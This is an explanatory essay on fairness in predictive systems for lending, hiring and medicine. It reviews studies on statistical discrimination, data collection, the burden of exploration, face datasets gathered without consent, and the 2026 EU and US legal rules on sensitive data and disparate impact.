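Without the question, the employer can only estimate an applicant's chance of having a record from their group's rate, which is 15% for A and 30% for B. The 15 people in A with records gain, and the 70 people in B without records lose. Economists call this use of group rates to judge individuals statistical discrimination.

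Agan and Starr (2018) tested for this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. The names suggested that the applicant was Black or white, and some applicants had a criminal record. When employers asked about records, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks than those with one.

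Before the law, employers that had to remove the question about criminal records called back white applicants 7% more often than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, the gap was 43%. Agan and Starr think the increase is too large to be explained by accurate guesses about who had a record, and that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race. If so, removing the question made employers' predictions noisier and also led employers to use a false belief about a group in place of a fact about each applicant.

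Studies disagree about the effect on actual jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated that these laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. After correcting errors in the record of which laws applied where, Burton and Wasser (2024) got a similar estimate from the same survey but found no clear effect in a much larger one. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that people with convictions became about 30% more likely to hold a government job, and found no sign of harm to young, less educated minority men.

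These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Agan and Starr studied callbacks from private companies, while Craigie studied public employers, which often have stricter hiring rules and less room to guess about applicants. Still, the findings show that hiding a fact does not always hurt the group it was meant to help.

Drug testing is the reverse case, because it gives employers more information about workers. *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2015) used differences in when US state laws changed to compare states that encouraged testing with states that did not. In industries where testing was common, laws that encouraged it raised Black employment by 7% to 30% and Black workers' relative wages by 1.4% to 13%. Less skilled Black men gained the most. Many people had expected testing to reduce Black employment.

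Her explanation is that employers had overestimated drug use by Black applicants, or at least could not rule it out, and the test let applicants who did not use drugs prove it. The ranges are wide because the estimates depend on which states and workers she compared, but both ends of each range are positive. These results show why a group's average result on a test is a poor guide to whether the test will harm the group. The effect depends on what employers assumed about the group before they had the test.

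Several states have banned employers from checking applicants' credit reports, partly to protect minority applicants, who tend to have worse credit. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson found that Black job-seekers became less likely to find work after the bans. They suggest that employers relied instead on interviews and other methods that were less informative about Black applicants than about white ones.

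A new test can also leave the mix of people hired unchanged. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2008) studied a retail chain with 1,363 stores that added a computerized personality test to its informal interviews. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the stores hired about the same share of them as before, and new employees of all groups stayed longer. The managers had probably been judging mostly the same qualities in interviews, but less accurately. Similarly, buying rent histories could help the bank choose better borrowers within each group without changing how many it approved from each.

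All of these studies measure who was called back, hired or kept on, not false negative rates.

### What practitioners try first

People who build these systems often think of data before constraints. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. The practitioners tended to focus on changing the training data, and collecting more of it was the most common remedy among teams that had tried to fix a problem. Practitioners wanted help deciding what to collect and learning, before customers complained, which groups their systems failed.

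Black and colleagues, drawing partly on their own work with developers, say that teams often pick a fairness measure somewhat arbitrarily and then try whatever might improve it, such as removing race from the model, changing the mix of data or adding a constraint. Most of the research they surveyed dealt with the modelling stage, and much less of it dealt with how to choose the outcome or collect the data.

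Black and colleagues asked 37 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course to explain a harm caused by a predictive system and propose a remedy. Several teams blamed "biased data" and recommended "more comprehensive data collection". That may be right, but this advice leaves open whether to look for more people, more facts about each person or a better record of the outcome.

The methods that could answer this have had little testing in real use. To test one properly, a company would have to keep its old model for comparison while it collected data under the new method, then wait for outcomes. In lending that could take two years, and the Upstart investigation shows how easily a company can replace its model before then.

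## Who bears the cost of the extra data, and does the law allow it?

Bank staff do most of the extra work of adding a fairness constraint, but collecting more data also requires something from people in group B, such as their time, their private records, or their willingness to take a loan they may be unable to repay.

Suppose the bank asks for three months of bank statements from every applicant it finds hard to score, and that this includes 100 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B. Each of them spends an hour finding the statements and waits another week for a decision, and a home buyer could lose the house during that week. The statements may also show payments to a therapist, a church or a divorce lawyer. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but the average applicant in B gives up five times as much time and privacy as the average applicant in A.

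In medicine, getting the extra fact may require a biopsy or a scan, which can cause harm. An applicant whom the bank still rejects after reading her statements has lost a week and some privacy with nothing in return, and people who supply training records mostly help later applicants. The bank can reduce these burdens by paying people for their time and keeping only the few numbers the model needs.

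### Sharing the burden of exploration

In the earlier example of experimental loans to seasonal workers, 28 of 100 borrowers defaulted before the bank knew to stop lending. Rival lenders may learn the same thing without bearing any of the losses.

*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) shows how large this advantage can be. It compares a decision-maker who learns only from its own choices with a free rider who can also watch someone else's. Regret is how much each one loses compared with always making the best choice. The first decision-maker's regret keeps growing, at best in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, while the free rider's can stay below a fixed limit forever. Standard learning methods keep trying every option occasionally, so the free rider can tell which options are bad without trying them itself.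 In the simplest case, it only needs to see what the other chooses, not how those choices turn out.

A rival could therefore wait for the bank to find out which seasonal workers repay, then offer those who do cheaper loans. The bank would have paid for the defaults and lost the good customers, so each lender has a reason to wait for another to lend to these workers first.

Free riding is harder when people differ. For that case, Jung and colleagues assume that the free rider can see the others' characteristics and results, and that its own characteristics are a suitable mixture of theirs. Similarly, loans to group A can replace experiments on group B only if the two groups share a pattern.

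A single decision-maker also has to divide experiments among the groups it serves. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows that the division with the least total loss of benefit can be very uneven. Suppose a hospital is testing a new treatment that, unknown to anyone, does nothing. The existing treatment has an average benefit of 0.7 for patients in group A and 0.5 for patients in group B, so a patient who gets the new treatment instead loses that benefit on average. The hospital needs about 41 tests to rule out the new treatment for A and about 80 to rule it out for B, because a larger difference is easier to detect. Tests on either group count toward both totals.

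| | Tests on A | Tests on B | Benefit lost by A | Benefit lost by B | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 41 | 80 | 29 | 40 | 69 |
| Lowest total loss | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Nash bargaining | 20 | 60 | 14 | 30 | 44 |

The hospital's total loss is smallest when it runs every test on group B, whose patients have less to lose because their existing treatment is worse. Baek and Farias prove that any method that minimizes total regret does this in the long run.

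The last row of the table uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining:

maximize log(A's gain) + log(B's gain)

A group's gain is how much less it loses than it would learning alone. Under the plan with the lowest total loss, B's gain is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule ranks any plan under which both groups gain above it. In this example, applying the rule gives A a gain of about 15 and B a gain of 10, and raises the total loss by about 10%. In a simulation with the same benefits and 3,000 decisions, Baek and Farias's method raised the total loss by 4.7%.

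They also used records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between people. The table gives the relative losses from wrong doses while a method learns which patients should get a low, medium or high dose.

| Racial group | Learning alone | Lowest total loss | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Second | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
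| Third | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the plan with the smallest total loss, the third group bears 90% of that loss. Nash bargaining cuts the group's loss by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. Patients in the second group might object, since their loss more than quadruples, but they still do far better than they would alone. These figures are calculated for a very large number of patients from a model fitted to the records, not measured in a trial.

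Groups can share the burden of testing only if tests on one group are informative about another. If they aren't, the bank can still take on more of the burden itself, for example by not telling credit agencies about defaults on its experimental loans.

### Data collected without consent

Pressure to fill a gap in their data quickly can lead companies to treat people badly. In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had targeted people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta. Google wanted the scans to make face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone work well for everyone. Several workers said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces, for example by calling the task a game. The people scanned received $5 gift cards. Google suspended the project after the report.

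Earlier that year, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs with added measurements of each face, to help make face recognition fairer. The photographers had chosen licences that let others reuse their pictures, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to this. NBC News found that getting a photograph removed was almost impossible, because IBM asked for a link to each picture and did not publish a list of them.

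Sony showed in 2025 that a company can treat the people in its photographs better. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, told them how it would use the pictures, and lets them withdraw. But FHIBE is about a hundredth the size of IBM's set, and Sony designed it for testing models, not for training a face recognition program from scratch. It is therefore good evidence that a company can measure an error gap using photographs collected with consent, but weaker evidence that it can close the gap that way.

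### Groups that would rather not be measured

Even with consent, a group may have reason not to want better predictions. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to want police surveillance to recognize them more accurately. A program with fewer false matches would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also make protesters easier to track.

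Groups may also doubt that researchers will use their data only for the announced purpose. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. The university's governing board paid $700,000 to settle the case in 2010.

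The usual reply is that being left out of the data also does harm. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai et al., 2016) reports that laboratories had wrongly told some Black patients that they carried a gene variant that causes a serious heart disease. The variants were harmless and fairly common among Black Americans, but the comparison groups had included too few Black people to reveal this. Simulations suggested that including even a small number would probably have prevented the mistakes.

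Refusing to supply data is most useful when people can also refuse the system. A patient can rarely choose which comparison group a laboratory uses, and a suspect cannot opt out of a police search. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after a program matched his old driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Staying out of the training data would not have protected him. But Hassein objects to the police using such programs at all, and making the matches more accurate would not resolve that objection. The argument for collecting more data to improve accuracy is much stronger for a diagnosis or a loan, where people usually benefit from an accurate prediction.

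### Asking one group for more

Group budgets, under which the bank gathers more facts about each member of B than of A, have a legal problem that most other kinds of data collection avoid, because the bank has to treat applicants differently based on their group. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other traits in "any aspect of a credit transaction", as quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Asking only Black applicants for bank statements would probably violate the act, even if the bank wanted to approve more of these applicants. EU law also bars direct discrimination by ethnic origin in services open to the public, with a narrow exception for measures that compensate for disadvantage.

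Several ways of adjusting a model have the same problem:

| Remedy | Needs group membership in training or testing? | Needs it when deciding? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of more people from B | Yes | No |
| A new fact about everyone | Only to check the gap | No |
| More facts about anyone who is hard to score | Only to check the gap | No |
| More facts about everyone in B | Yes | Yes |
| A constraint during training (reductions method) | Yes | No |
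| Different cutoffs or lotteries for each group | Yes | Yes |

The law does not favour data collection over constraints in general, but it does in some cases. For example, US employers may not use different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, but they may test everyone on a new skill if the test meets the other rules on discrimination.

Removing group membership from the final decision does not make a constraint neutral. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, invented hiring data in which women tended to have longer hair and less work experience. A model trained under a constraint could not use sex in its decisions, so it favoured long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. The bank's constrained model might similarly favour seasonal workers because most of them belong to B, rather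 than because they are more likely to repay.

That could also create legal risk. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, the CFPB's new credit rules still treat using stand-ins for protected traits as intentional discrimination. A fact that predicts repayment is easier to defend.

### European rules on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act requires some attention to data gaps. *Article 10*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets data requirements for high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems, must keep track of where their data came from and why it was first collected, and must look for biases and gaps. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article sets no limit on error gaps and no minimum number of records,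 so it gives the bank a reason to look for a shortage but no measure of how much data would be enough.

To check whether a model makes more mistakes about an ethnic minority, the bank has to know who belongs to that minority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, normally prohibits processing information about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so the bank needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them. The AI Act originally dealt with the conflict between checking for bias and the GDPR's prohibition through an exception in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) analyses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*.

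In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception with a wider one in a new Article 4a. The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers providers of other systems and the organisations that use AI systems, so a bank that bought its model from another company can now check it for bias. All of them have to meet strict conditions:

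| Condition | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | It has to consider these alternatives first and record why they would not work |
| No other party receives or has access to the sensitive data | Another lender cannot rely on the exception to send it records marked with ethnicity |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and controlled access | It cannot simply add ethnicity to its ordinary customer files |
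| Deletion once the bias is corrected, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first | It may be unable to use the same data to check whether the gap returns |

The bank must also comply with the rest of the GDPR. The exception fits into that law because the European Union classifies detecting and correcting bias as a matter of substantial public interest, which the GDPR provides for. The exception covers finding and fixing a gap, but does not permit the bank to demand more documents from one ethnic group.

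The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, as National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that limit. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, but it delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A European bank may use ethnicity data to check for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require it to carry out that check.

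A separate proposal would amend the GDPR to allow the processing of sensitive data for developing and operating AI, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. This permission could cover more than correcting bias.

### What US lenders may ask

In the United States, a lender's access to data on race and sex depends on the kind of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), restricts the collection of this information in some cases and requires it in others (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

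| Kind of credit | Can the lender ask about race and sex? |
|---|---|
| Mortgages on a person's main home | It generally must ask, but applicants may decline to answer |
| Small-business loans | Lenders covered by a new rule must ask about the owners from January 2028 |
| Credit cards, car loans and most other consumer credit | It generally may not ask, except to test its own compliance with the law |

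Lenders will collect less data under the small-business rule than regulators had planned. In May 2026, the CFPB removed the loan's price, the reasons for any denial, and detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity from the required data, and set 1 January 2028 as the compliance date. Researchers will be able to see whether approval rates differ between groups, but will have less information to explain why.

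Lenders that cannot ask often estimate race from a person's surname and address. These guesses can hide part of an error gap. In the bank's first table, the model was wrong about 12% of A's 1,000 applicants and 30% of B's 200. Suppose the bank guesses the group wrongly for 50 people from each, and that the model's error rates for these people are typical of their true groups:

| | People | Mistakes | Error rate |
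|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed to be in A (950 from A, 50 from B) | 1,000 | 129 | 12.9% |
| Guessed to be in B (150 from B, 50 from A) | 200 | 51 | 25.5% |

The measured gap is 12.6 points, but the true gap is 18. If the bank used the same guesses to decide whose records to buy, a quarter of the records it bought for group B would describe people in group A.

Until 2026, a bank could also learn more about an under-measured racial group through a special purpose credit program. Lenders use these programs to lend to people they would probably refuse under their usual standards. Under certain conditions, the bank could limit a program to one racial group and ask applicants their race to check that they qualified. The CFPB has now barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex this way. The bank could still offer experimental loans to anyone whose chance of repaying is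 uncertain.

### Could a lender have to collect better data?

A policy has a disparate impact if it treats everyone alike but harms one group much more than another. Where the law forbids unjustified disparate impact, a lender may have to give up a policy if another would serve the same purpose with less harm to that group. The other policy is called a less discriminatory alternative, and it might include gathering better data.

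For about 50 years, Regulation B let a lender defend a policy with a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless less disparate means could reasonably meet that need as well. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* quotes the rule. In April 2026, the CFPB removed the rule and declared that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims at all. It pointed out that the Supreme Court has recognized such claims under other laws but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them.

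The change took effect on 21 July. Fair housing groups and others had sued in May, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the case may well end up in the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

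Other agencies have made similar changes since April 2025, when the president ordered them to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to drop its disparate-impact rules for housing and leave questions of disparate impact to the courts. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money in December 2025, according to another HUD document. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

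These agencies can change their regulations, but not the statutes or the Supreme Court's decisions. As of December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Area | Are disparate-impact claims possible? |
|---|---|
| Credit in general | Not under the CFPB's current rule, which two lawsuits challenge |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Employment | Yes, under a 1971 Supreme Court decision and a 1991 statute |
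| Programmes with federal money | Several agencies have dropped them, and since 2001 private individuals have been unable to sue on this ground |
| State law | Yes, in some states |

Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A mortgage lender therefore still has reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives, even if a credit card company in some states has less reason to.

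It is unsettled whether gathering data would count as a less discriminatory alternative. The old credit rule did not limit "means" to changes in the model, and buying rent histories is a realistic way for a lender to judge applicants with little credit history. But in a 1988 employment case, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the cost of an alternative helps determine whether it would work as well for the employer. A lender could therefore object that new data would cost more than adjusting its existing model.

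Courts in disparate-impact cases also usually compare approval rates, not error rates. Suppose rent histories let the bank replace the 12 defaulters it approves in group B with 12 people who would repay. Its error rate for B would fall from 30% to 18%, and its false negative rate from 30% to 22.5%. But it would still approve 124 of the group's 200 applicants, so a court looking only at approval rates would see no improvement.

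Someone suing the bank would also have to show that the alternative would work, even though the bank has not yet collected the data. A pilot with past borrowers could provide that evidence, but usually only the bank has the loan records needed to run one.
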